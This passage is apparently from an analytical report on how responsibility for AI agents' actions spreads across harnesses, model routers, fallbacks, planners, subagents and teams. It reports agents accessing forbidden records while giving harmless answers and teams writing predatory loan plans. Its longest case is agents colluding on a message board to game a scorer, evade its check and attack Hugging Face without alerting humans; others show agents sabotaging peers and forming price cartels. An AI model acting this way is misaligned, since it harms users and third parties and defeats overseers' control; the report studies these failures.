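OpenAI reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. It calls these experiments preliminary and gives no rate, so readers cannot tell how many dangerous actions would have got through.

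### Violations behind a harmless answer

The company's agent finally told the employee that the test accounts were gone, with no hint of a problem. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how much such final answers can leave out. They wrote 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. The requests were harmless, but each task included records that the agents had no permission to use. Software logged every tool call, record access and message between agents, and checked the logs after each run.

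The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness, mostly with teams of agents. They scored task completion and rule-following from 0 to 1, and more violations or more serious ones lowered the rule-following score. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest completion score, 0.82, but scored 0.43 for rule-following and 0.21 for access to records. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenClaw harness scored lower on completion (0.56) but higher on rule-following (0.77). Agents typically chose a sensible tool but used it on the wrong record. Violations increased with the number of actions, as expected from the retry calculation.

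A grader who read only the answers would have passed many of these runs. The scores show that the harnesses gave the agents access to forbidden tools and records. Code that enforced the scoring rules would have made the forbidden calls fail. The scores do not measure deliberate disobedience, because the agents never saw the detailed rules and a call to a merely unnecessary tool counted as a minor violation.

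### Whether code is a co-author

These cases support attributing an agent's actions partly to its code. A default setting determines whether the planner's deletion goes to a practice copy or to live records. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible through one interface and permanent through the other. The model's output alone does not determine what was done, so an account of the action is incomplete without the code.

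Ordinary code is not an author, because it cannot respond to reasons. A faulty printing press that drops the word "not" from a leaflet about a medicine reverses the leaflet's advice, but nobody would call the press a second author.

The writer of the leaflet did not give the reversed advice either. Similarly, code can make it wrong to attribute an outcome to the model, but that does not make the code the author. In the example of the empty field, the model requested a deletion from the practice copy, and nobody requested one from the live database. The engineer who chose the default is the person to ask about the live deletion.

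Like code, a bank's lending rules don't weigh reasons, but they are still part of how the bank lends. Someone who treats the whole system as the actor can use this as a good argument for counting code as part of that actor. The argument doesn't support the claim that the retry loop or the approval rule acted on its own.

The argument about reasons is much weaker against a reviewing model, because its verdict depends on the user's request and the likely harm. Codex's reviewer also returns a rationale. Anyone who attributes the deletion command to the planner's model should therefore attribute a mistaken approval to the reviewer's model. The planner's model would have been wrong to propose the deletion, and the reviewer's model would have been wrong to find consent where there was none.

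### Whether approval makes the approver the author

Approving an action makes the approver responsible for it too, without reducing the proposer's responsibility. If a clerk prepares a payment and a manager reads the invoice and signs, the manager cannot later claim that the clerk alone paid it.

How much responsibility a person takes on by approving an action depends on what they could see and refuse. Suppose the company's employee had approved a request to delete 4,100 inactive test accounts. That approval would not have covered deleting the accounts of 1,900 paying customers, which the request did not mention. If the request had listed them, the employee would fully share responsibility for the decision.

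By this standard, most clicks on permission requests transfer very little responsibility. When about 95% of people approve a dangerous command after 50 requests, the person who clicks is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than to an author. Codex users come closer to making a real decision when, after the reviewer refuses an action, they select that exact action and approve it for one more attempt. According to OpenAI, the approval does not cover similar actions, and the reviewer may still refuse. A user who approves a specific action after a warning can hardly deny responsibility for it.

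The company's employee did not approve any specific command and accepted only the general risk of letting them all run. An experienced user might take the same risk but watch the agent closely enough to interrupt it. That works only if the user has time to react, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

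## When one model is asked and another acts

The company's planner used the same model that had answered in the chat window, so the employee had at least questioned the right model. Users of many current products can't be sure of this, because the software may send a question about values to one model and the next task to another while showing a single product name.

### Routers

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has a router called Auto, which picks a model for each request. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, Auto bases its choice on which models are available and, in some versions of the product, how complex the task is. It works in both Copilot's chat and its cloud agent. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) lists two Claude models and two GPT models among the models Auto could choose in chat.

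A developer could therefore ask Copilot whether it would ever delete files without permission and get an answer from an OpenAI model. The developer could then give the cloud agent a task, and an Anthropic model might issue the commands. If those commands deleted files, neither model would have contradicted itself. The risk is smaller within one session because GitHub avoids switching models partway through. It found that switching costs more without improving quality much.

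In August 2025, OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones (OpenAI, *GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). A short question about values would probably have gone to the fast model and a difficult task to the reasoning model. The next month, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that single messages on sensitive or emotional topics might go to a model designed to handle them with more care. On its Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI no longer switches from fast replies to longer reasoning for complex requests, but it may still switch for safety.

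### Fallbacks

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed queries on some dangerous topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Smaller models called classifiers detect these queries, as Anthropic explains in a post about its biology safeguards.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for Fable models. Requests about offensive hacking may go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology, chemistry or the development of frontier language models may go to Opus 5. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The classifiers check everything in the model's input, including memory and files, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

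Someone who asks Fable in general terms whether it would help with a cyberattack may well get Fable's own answer. If the same person then asks for attack code, Opus 4.8 handles the request. This switch happens on the topics where people most want to know a model's values, so the 5% figure understates how much it matters.

A less capable model may behave better or worse than a more capable one. Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than Fable 5 in Andon Labs' business simulations, but Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan's tests covered ordinary work, so they are only weak evidence of how the models behave on the biology requests that are rerouted from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.

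Some switches between models have nothing to do with the topic. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that users of Claude Code can name up to three substitutes for when the main model is overloaded. Each substitution lasts one turn and triggers a notice, which is the first visible sign that anyone has set up a substitute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes how subscribers to the $200 plan move to an older model once they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

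### Planners, executors and subagents

Claude Code has a setting called `opusplan`, in which an Opus model plans the work and a cheaper Sonnet model carries it out. A user who asks about values during planning gets an answer from Opus, but Sonnet later issues the commands. The model versions depend on the provider. Anthropic's service currently uses Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, while Microsoft Foundry uses Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5.

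Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, in which Sonnet or Haiku runs the whole task and consults Opus on hard decisions. The cheaper model both answers the user's questions and issues the commands, so the user is questioning the model that acts. Opus influences the result only through its advice. It receives the full conversation, but according to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the cheaper model decides when to consult it and no setting can force a consultation. Even a cautious advisor therefore cannot prevent a deletion that the cheaper model never asks about.

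Subagents can also run on smaller models. By default, a user-defined subagent in Claude Code runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it. But the main model can choose a different model for each subagent, and a user can force nearly all subagents onto Haiku to save money. The main model would then answer the user's questions while Haiku issued the subagents' commands.

The subagents also start without Claude Code's general instructions, and most of them lack the tool for asking the user questions. If the main model promises to ask before deleting anything, a subagent without that tool cannot ask the user directly when it is about to delete something. It can only stop and report back, or continue.

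### A new version under an old name

A developer may also replace the model between the question and the action. ChatGPT's "Latest" menu option switches to a new version when OpenAI releases one. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* explains that earlier conversations, including what users have shared about their goals and preferences, can carry over to newer models. The new model therefore acts after the old one answered the question about values, possibly with that answer in its input.

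In Claude Code, model names such as "opus" and "haiku" point to newer versions over time. A user who saved a session on Haiku 4.5 under the "haiku" setting may resume it on Haiku 5.5, with the same history but different weights.

The problem is likely to grow as agents run for longer. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* names GPT-6 Astra as the dots' model at launch and explains that a dot keeps the same memory whether its owner uses the app or texts it. A dot that runs for a few years could easily outlast the model that answered its owner's first questions. The owner can ask again after each model change, but only if someone announces it.

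### Twenty risky calls

Suppose a task includes 20 risky calls, each of which could produce a forbidden command. The model that the user questioned keeps to its stated values 99% of the time. If it makes all 20 calls, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Now suppose it makes only two of the calls, and a cheaper model that complies 95% of the time makes the other 18. The chance becomes

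1 − 0.99² × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 61%

The questioned model's answer was equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it described only a tenth of the risky calls.

| Calls by the 99% model | Calls by the 95% model | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 15 | 5 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 2 | 18 | 0.92 | 61% |
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 64% |

The last column assumes that a violation in one call doesn't change the chance of a violation in another. This is rarely exactly true, because calls in the same task share much of their input. If one misleading note caused all the violations, they would cluster in a few runs, and the 61% could fall as low as 5%. If no two violations occurred in the same run, it could rise to 92%. The 18% could likewise be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

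The expected number of violations is the same whether or not the violations are independent. In the split task, the cheaper model, which nobody questioned, accounts for 0.90 of the expected 0.92 violations.

Splitting a task between models can also make it safer. If the questioned model complied 95% of the time and the executor 99%, giving the executor 18 of the 20 calls would cut the chance of at least one violation from 64% to about 25%. The user is wrong to apply one model's rate to another model's calls, regardless of which model complies more often.

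### The same files on three models

Kang and colleagues studied what happens when an operator replaces an agent's model and keeps everything else. In their November 2026 study, they write an agent as

A = (M, Σ, P)

where M is the model, Σ is the persona, memory and standing rules that the operator supplies, and P is the task and its format. A transition replaces M and leaves Σ and P unchanged. The agent has drifted if its behaviour changes by more than it does when the same model runs again in a fresh session.

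They gave the same files to GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The memory described three times the agent had resisted pressure, such as declining a manager's request to skip a verification step. The researchers then tested each model on 96 workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields, with the files, without them, and with an added reminder. Including repeats, there were 5,760 runs.

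Every model stated a strong commitment in every run, but with the standard files GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. Replacing Gemma with GLM would have roughly doubled the violations, and an operator who checked only the stated commitment would not have noticed the increase.

Some replacements made little difference. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, about as much as repeated runs of the same model. Gemma and DeepSeek differed by 2.5 points, but the 95% interval (0.1 to 5.3) barely excludes zero, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the 3.3-point difference between Gemma and GLM, which has an interval of 0.7 to 6.2.

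The files themselves raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, from the lowest of the three models to the highest, but had no clear effect on the other two. An operator who had seen the files work on Gemma could wrongly expect them to work on a replacement model. Kang and colleagues also tried a reminder that the agent's values remained unchanged after a recent update, but it had no significant effect on any model.

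How an agent stores its memory may matter too. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which notes with a fixed structure transferred reliably to a new model, while compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points. The company's memory note was a compressed one in ordinary language. Goyal and Ray measured accuracy, so their result does not show that a new model would break more rules.

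In each of Kang and colleagues' runs, the model that stated the commitment also made the choice, so the violation rates do not measure how often one model breaks another's commitment. The evidence about replacing one model with another comes from comparing separate runs. No run changed models halfway, and none used a router or a planner with an executor.

The study is also a limited guide to real upgrades. The models came from three different developers, so the results may not apply to a move from one Claude or GPT version to the next. The agents chose from lists of options and issued no commands. The researchers wrote the agents' memory, whereas a working agent's notes come from months of calls to its earlier model and may suit that model better than its successor.

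### What a planner's promise covers

Suppose the company changes its agent so that the planner only assigns work and the cheaper model issues every database command. The planner's model has stated that it would never delete customer records without authorisation. If the cheaper model then deletes them, has the planner's model acted against its stated value?

A person's promise not to do something normally also covers getting someone else to do it. A landlord who promises to stay out of a tenant's flat breaks that promise by sending a cousin in to look around. Likewise, the planner acts against its stated value if it orders the deletion of accounts that nobody has authorised it to delete, whichever weights produce the deletion command. OpenAI's rules also prohibit getting round a restriction by delegating.

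The planner's promise covers less when the delegate exceeds its instructions. Suppose the planner tells the cheaper model to remove only test accounts, and after an error that model also deletes paying customers' invoices. An employer might have to pay for an employee's mistake like this, but it would be odd to accuse the employer of lying about their own intentions. The planner could still be at fault for careless delegation, for example if its message left out the rule against deleting customer records.

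The comparison works better when the planner has more control. A principal usually chooses the delegate, sets the terms and can check the work. When Claude starts a subagent, it writes the task message and can often choose the model, so the comparison is fairly good. The comparison is weaker for `opusplan`, because the user has already chosen Sonnet as the executor and Opus only supplies the plan.

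The comparison fails for routers, fallbacks and new versions. When a classifier diverts a request from Fable to Opus, Fable gives Opus no instructions. When OpenAI replaces a model, OpenAI chooses the successor. Attributing the second model's actions to the first would therefore be a mistake.

Even when a planner's promise covers a delegated action, it is a poor predictor of that action. In the split task with 20 risky calls, the planner could mean its promise and pass every rule on to the executor, and the executor would still break the rules in 5% of its calls. A user who wants to know what the executor will do has to test it on the planner's actual instructions.

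### One name for several models

Customers often know only a product's name, so they may reasonably take an answer from "Copilot" or "ChatGPT" as a statement about the whole product. The company chose the name and the routing, and it benefits when people trust the name. These are good reasons to hold the company responsible for a misleading answer, as the Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's.

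One model's answer is not necessarily a promise for every model offered under the same name. By Pettit's test for groups, the company would first have to adopt the answer as its own, for example by repeating it in a contract, and it may not know the answer exists.

The post that Willison quotes comes closer to a promise for a whole product. In that public post, Turley, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that the company's goal in routing was to "always deliver answers aligned with our Model Spec". That sets one standard for every model a message might reach. But it describes a goal and refers to answers, so reading it as a guarantee about an agent's commands would be a stretch. GitHub would find it harder to make such a commitment for Copilot, whose models come from developers with different published rules.

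A shared name is also weak evidence that two models behave alike. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so a customer who had questioned one would have learned little about the other.

Some users care more about the model than the name. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a campaign called Keep4o objected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the reasons people gave in posts about the change, and the lack of an equivalent alternative accounted for 17.3% of them. Campaigners are not typical users, but they evidently saw the replacement as a different thing under the same name.

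A company can make a firmer promise about a whole product if code enforces the rule, because a harness that blocks unapproved deletions blocks them whichever model the router selects.

### What a disclosure should name

Before relying on a model's stated values, a user needs to know whether that model will be the one that acts. A disclosure should give the exact version that answered the question, because a name like "opus" can mean different models on different services. It should also list every model that can issue commands, including those used by subagents and fallbacks, and roughly what share of the risky calls each one makes. Without the shares, a reader could not tell the 18% case from the 61% case.

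The disclosure should also explain what causes a switch, such as a difficult task, a flagged topic, an overloaded server, a spending limit or a new release. For a new release, it should give the date and list the memory files that carried over. Finally, it should report how each acting model behaved in tests in the same harness, since a list of names doesn't show this.

Some products already give users partial information about which model acted. GitHub shows which model produced each Copilot response, and Anthropic labels answers that come from a fallback model. Claude Code can also list the model that each running subagent uses. This information helps investigators after an incident, but a label that appears with a finished response comes too late for a user who would have objected to the model.

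Disclosure also depends on choices that developers can change. One of Fable 5's safeguards, for requests about developing frontier language models, was initially invisible to users. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* quotes the company's announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from then on. Businesses that build on Anthropic's API must set up fallbacks themselves, so they decide whether their customers see a notice.

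A short disclosure would be enough for the company's maintenance agent. It would name the planner's model, note that an employee had questioned that model only in a chat without tools, and give the results of any tests on a practice database. It would also name the cheaper model in the search subagent, which nobody had questioned.

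## Whether a group of agents does what its members would refuse

When a task is split between different models, it can go wrong because the second model is less careful than the one the user questioned. This can't be the explanation when every agent runs on the same model. Suppose that model refuses a job when one call receives the whole request, but a team of agents running on it completes the job. The refusal was genuine, but anyone who relied on it to predict the team's behaviour would have been wrong.

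### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another while one agent wrote a proposal for a client. Each request was modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had formally alleged to be unlawful. The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's code. The projects were a system for recommending news articles and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

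A separate model scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using an ethics rubric adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For the software, Shen and colleagues ran the finished code and counted the misinformation it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The ethics score measures how far the work departed from Anthropic's published standard, and they do not claim that it determines what is ethical.

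With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. One of the widest gaps came from a task in which a regional bank wanted more profitable consumer loans. The single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Shen, Zhu and colleagues describe both responses in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers. It added a compliance plan designed to limit attention from regulators.

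Refusals explain about 22% of the ethics gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy tasks, because single agents refused more often and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. On the original scale from 1 to 7, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also rated the single agents' work higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 for the teams on the converted scale. The scoring model gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so it probably overstated the gap somewhat.

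### Ignored emails

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams did worse. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents asked for a web search or a financial projection did their part without considering the ethics. A single agent given the whole request always discussed the ethics. Dividing the work left out any concern that nobody had written into the smaller assignments.

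Some agents objected, but others ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones. The agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those still taking part, so it was less likely to refuse the client. In one run with the software team, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second coder had already written a more balanced method, yet it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

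These teams differ from the voting example, in which every subagent opposed the deletion. Some members of the consultancy objected and others were willing, so the proposal did not go against every member's judgement. It is also misleading to say the willing agents did something they would refuse. The model refused when given the whole request, but an agent asked only for a financial projection has little reason to refuse. This is closer to Thompson's problem of many hands than to a group with a mind of its own.

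People can deliberately divide harmful work this way. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces for Claude subagents.

### Better models, uneven improvement

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated for safety in agents. The table gives the team's ethics score minus the single agent's.

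| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in the first two rows. On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both by about 0.21, so the newer model's teams improved but still scored lower than its single agents.

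The result also varied between model families. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as Opus 4.1's, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini did not show the same pattern. GPT-4.1's ethics scores were already low when it worked alone, which left less room for a team to do worse, and GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the required format.

The team's size and structure mattered much less than the model. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and with flat, hierarchical and random structures. The main influence on ethics was the share of agents instructed to ignore it.

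*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap did not stay small after Opus 4.5, which suggests it was not simply a weakness of older models. The paper's sepsis team had one project manager and eight coders. It was instructed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis.

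No system could meet both goals, so each agent or team had to choose which one to sacrifice. Discharging everyone would cost $50,000, and each treatment adds $3,500. A budget of $100,000 pays for 14 treatments, enough for at most half of the sepsis cases. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost across all patients to $1,445.

Teams running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their figures for the same model are not directly comparable. But a company could not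 have used Mythos Preview's small gap on the news task to predict its large gap on the sepsis task.

### Nobody's job

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. To look for it in the sepsis teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read every transcript and record whether any agent tested the finished system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for these behaviours.

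That is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't come from an experiment on the behaviours themselves. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels even though it was instructed to rely on quoted evidence. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The attempted remedies give more direct evidence. Neither a group chat nor peer review reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. With this remedy, sepsis teams did about as well as single agents. News teams came within a few points, except the Opus 4.6 teams, which remained 8 points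 behind.

This qualifies the finding that a team's structure matters little. Changing who could email whom made little difference in the consultancy, but making one agent responsible for the whole result made a large difference in the software teams. The weights were the same with and without a safety lead, so the harm depended on how the work was organised. That supports treating the whole system as the actor. Someone who treats the model as the actor can reply that a better model would check the finished system without being assigned to. The reply has some force, but a coding agent that edits files outside its assignment can also cause harm, and developers train models to stay within their instructions.

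### Moral judgements in company

A team may also change what its members judge acceptable. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models standard moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

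In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, all six models rated the harm more acceptable in a group than alone, although for GPT-4.1 the increase was statistically significant only in groups of three. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by an estimated factor of about 1.8 (0.594 in log-odds). Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley by flipping a switch.

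Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research attributes their shift to greater attention to consequences, whereas Keshmirian and colleagues found that some models became less sensitive to moral rules in groups and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. *MAEBE* (2025) found that a single model's moral preferences did not generally predict those of a group, partly because agents pushed one another's answers towards the ends of the scale.

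These studies show that discussion can change a model's stated values without any division of labour. They are weaker evidence about actions, because approving of a sacrifice in a philosophical dilemma is not the same as breaking a rule. The models in Keshmirian and colleagues' study are also now well behind the best available. Still, the studies give a company a reason to question agents again after they have talked to one another.

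### Copies that agree and copies that fight

Copies of a model working as a team can fail to combine what they know, which suggests that the team is not simply one actor in several places. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts given to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts given to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

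The company's deletion had a similar cause, since no message included both the subscription status and the company's rule. This kind of failure does not require bad values.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, agents that had to share a computing system all sent constant requests to try to get their jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent's decision to ask more often made sense on its own, and the agents never decided together to flood the system. So many agents made the same mistake at once because they shared the same weights, but the size of the harm depended on how many agents were running.

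Copies of a model can also work against one another. Anthropic gave three agents running on the same model access to one server and told each to convert the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon began sabotaging one another's work, in some cases by locking the others out. "The model" is a poor name for the actor here because the three agents had incompatible goals. Arbel and colleagues, who count agents by their goals, would presumably count three.

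The model still affected how the fight ended. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and the Mythos 5 agents made a truce in 98% of their runs. With Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, force usually decided the matter or the agents reached no settlement at all. Anthropic notes that its more capable models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater capability did not simply make them more cooperative.

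### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

Unlike these groups, which people had set up, the group that attacked Hugging Face formed without anyone setting it up. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and intended each to work in isolation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next.

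Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many had exercises that could not be solved as intended, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any solution that showed signs of cheating. Much of the group's effort went into defeating this check, which OpenAI did not use.

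One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same exercise, then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, but this one sent some assignments once the attack was under way. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, and most were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

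Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a very large budget left objected that it would lose its own chance, then agreed, reasoning "Sacrifice rational". Others put their own exercises first. The agent that had proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt because it judged the danger to its score too high.

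Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The broad numbers are more reliable than any explanation of why a particular agent acted.

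### The case for a collective actor

The group achieved things that probably no member could have achieved alone, even with a much longer run. It also had something like rules. Agents announced plans, claimed ownership of shared resources and gave others time to object. One agent asked the board for permission to email a real person about access to a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied, so the group stopped something that a member had been prepared to do.

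In *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, Leech and Fraser (2026) describe the group as having an identity, a dialect and a hierarchy based on merit. They add that agents treated the board as an authority, apparently equal to a developer's instructions. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, such text should have had no authority by default.

The agents' reasoning only partly supports that last claim. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour of recruitment. Each agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 as motivated by an interest in the scorer, but only 25 by a direct assignment or division of labour and 21 by a wish to help other agents. Most seem to have joined because the attack might help with their own exercise, though many also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit.

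By Pettit's standards, this group is in one respect a better candidate for agency than a designed team, because its members could ignore the board, refuse an assignment or veto a plan. The group also continued after some of its members had gone. Agents that arrived after 13 July found the board and adopted conventions earlier agents had invented.

The board did less well on rational unity. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead, and others overwrote work that their owners had asked them to leave alone. No agent could speak for the board as a whole. Some agents began to sign their messages so that others could check who had sent them, but a signature did not commit the group. The board therefore had no stated values of its own to violate, even if it was organised enough to act.

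### The case for the model

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their exercise, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One dismissed the objection with the words "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found an agent that refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. The researchers found no agent that alerted a human, and only a handful that considered it.

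Here, agents had the information they needed to object and attacked anyway, so the group mostly did what its members were willing to do. In the bank's consultancy, by contrast, dividing the work left many agents without that information. Each willing member of the attacking group showed a gap between its judgement and its actions, much as Mythos 5 did in the replays of its attack on an open-source project.

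About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, which OpenAI says it had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI also trains its leading models to communicate through an official tool when they have one. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised a channel, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply.

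A disposition in the weights is also the most likely link between the two groups of agents that used message boards. OpenAI erased the first group's board on 6 July, when it replaced the software that hosted it. New agents built another board two days later. They could not have learned the idea from the erased messages, but their model had been trained while the earlier board existed.

The model does not fully explain the attack, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up most of the rest, also took part. Attacks of this kind became far rarer in OpenAI's experiments with a production harness, which is another reason not to treat the behaviour as fixed in the weights.

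Anderson offers two ways to describe the group's effect. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm may itself be an agent less aligned than its members. He also points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were therefore not a fair sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and some of them might have broken the rules without encouragement.

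Anderson's first description is enough to explain the published facts. A model trained to persist and collaborate faced an impossible exercise, found others in the same position and took their conduct as a reason to continue. The second description adds a convenient name for what 700 agents did together, but it predicts little that the first does not. The second would be more useful if investigators found the group pursuing a goal that few of its members shared. In this group, most members individually had the main goal of deceiving the scorer.

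### Designed teams and groups nobody asked for

The operator of a designed team knows which agents belong to it, what each may do and when the team starts work, so the operator can test the whole team before using it. If the team writes a predatory loan proposal, it makes sense to say that the team wrote it and that the operator is responsible for how the work was divided. Published studies have measured the difference between how single agents and teams behave, so an operator who tested only one agent and then deployed 12 can hardly call the team's behaviour unforeseeable.

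The group that attacked Hugging Face had no such boundary. It could be the 700 attackers, the 1,200 agents that used the board, or all the agents that might have found the board. Nobody could have questioned the group about its values in advance, because it did not exist until the exercises began. Anthropic's pricing experiments are an intermediate case, because people chose the members but the agents formed a cartel on their own. Researchers placed three to eight competing sellers in a market and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's public prices to the penny.

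Nobody at OpenAI asked for the group or assigned its work, so the company is not responsible in the way that the designer of a team is. But it trained the model to collaborate, launched the agents together and gave many of them impossible exercises. It also had a warning on 27 June, when staff investigating a security alert linked it to agents in an earlier run that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognize the significance of this at the time.

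The remedies differ too. An operator can appoint a safety lead in a team it has designed, but not in a group it does not know about. To prevent such groups, a developer has to separate the agents properly and watch for contact between them. OpenAI now has software that monitors agents' reasoning and alerts staff, and says the software would have alerted them more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also plans to train models to resist messages from unverified channels. That training must still let models heed useful warnings, since the messages that agents ignored in Shen and colleagues' consultancy were objections.

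## Whether a violation can be traced to one component

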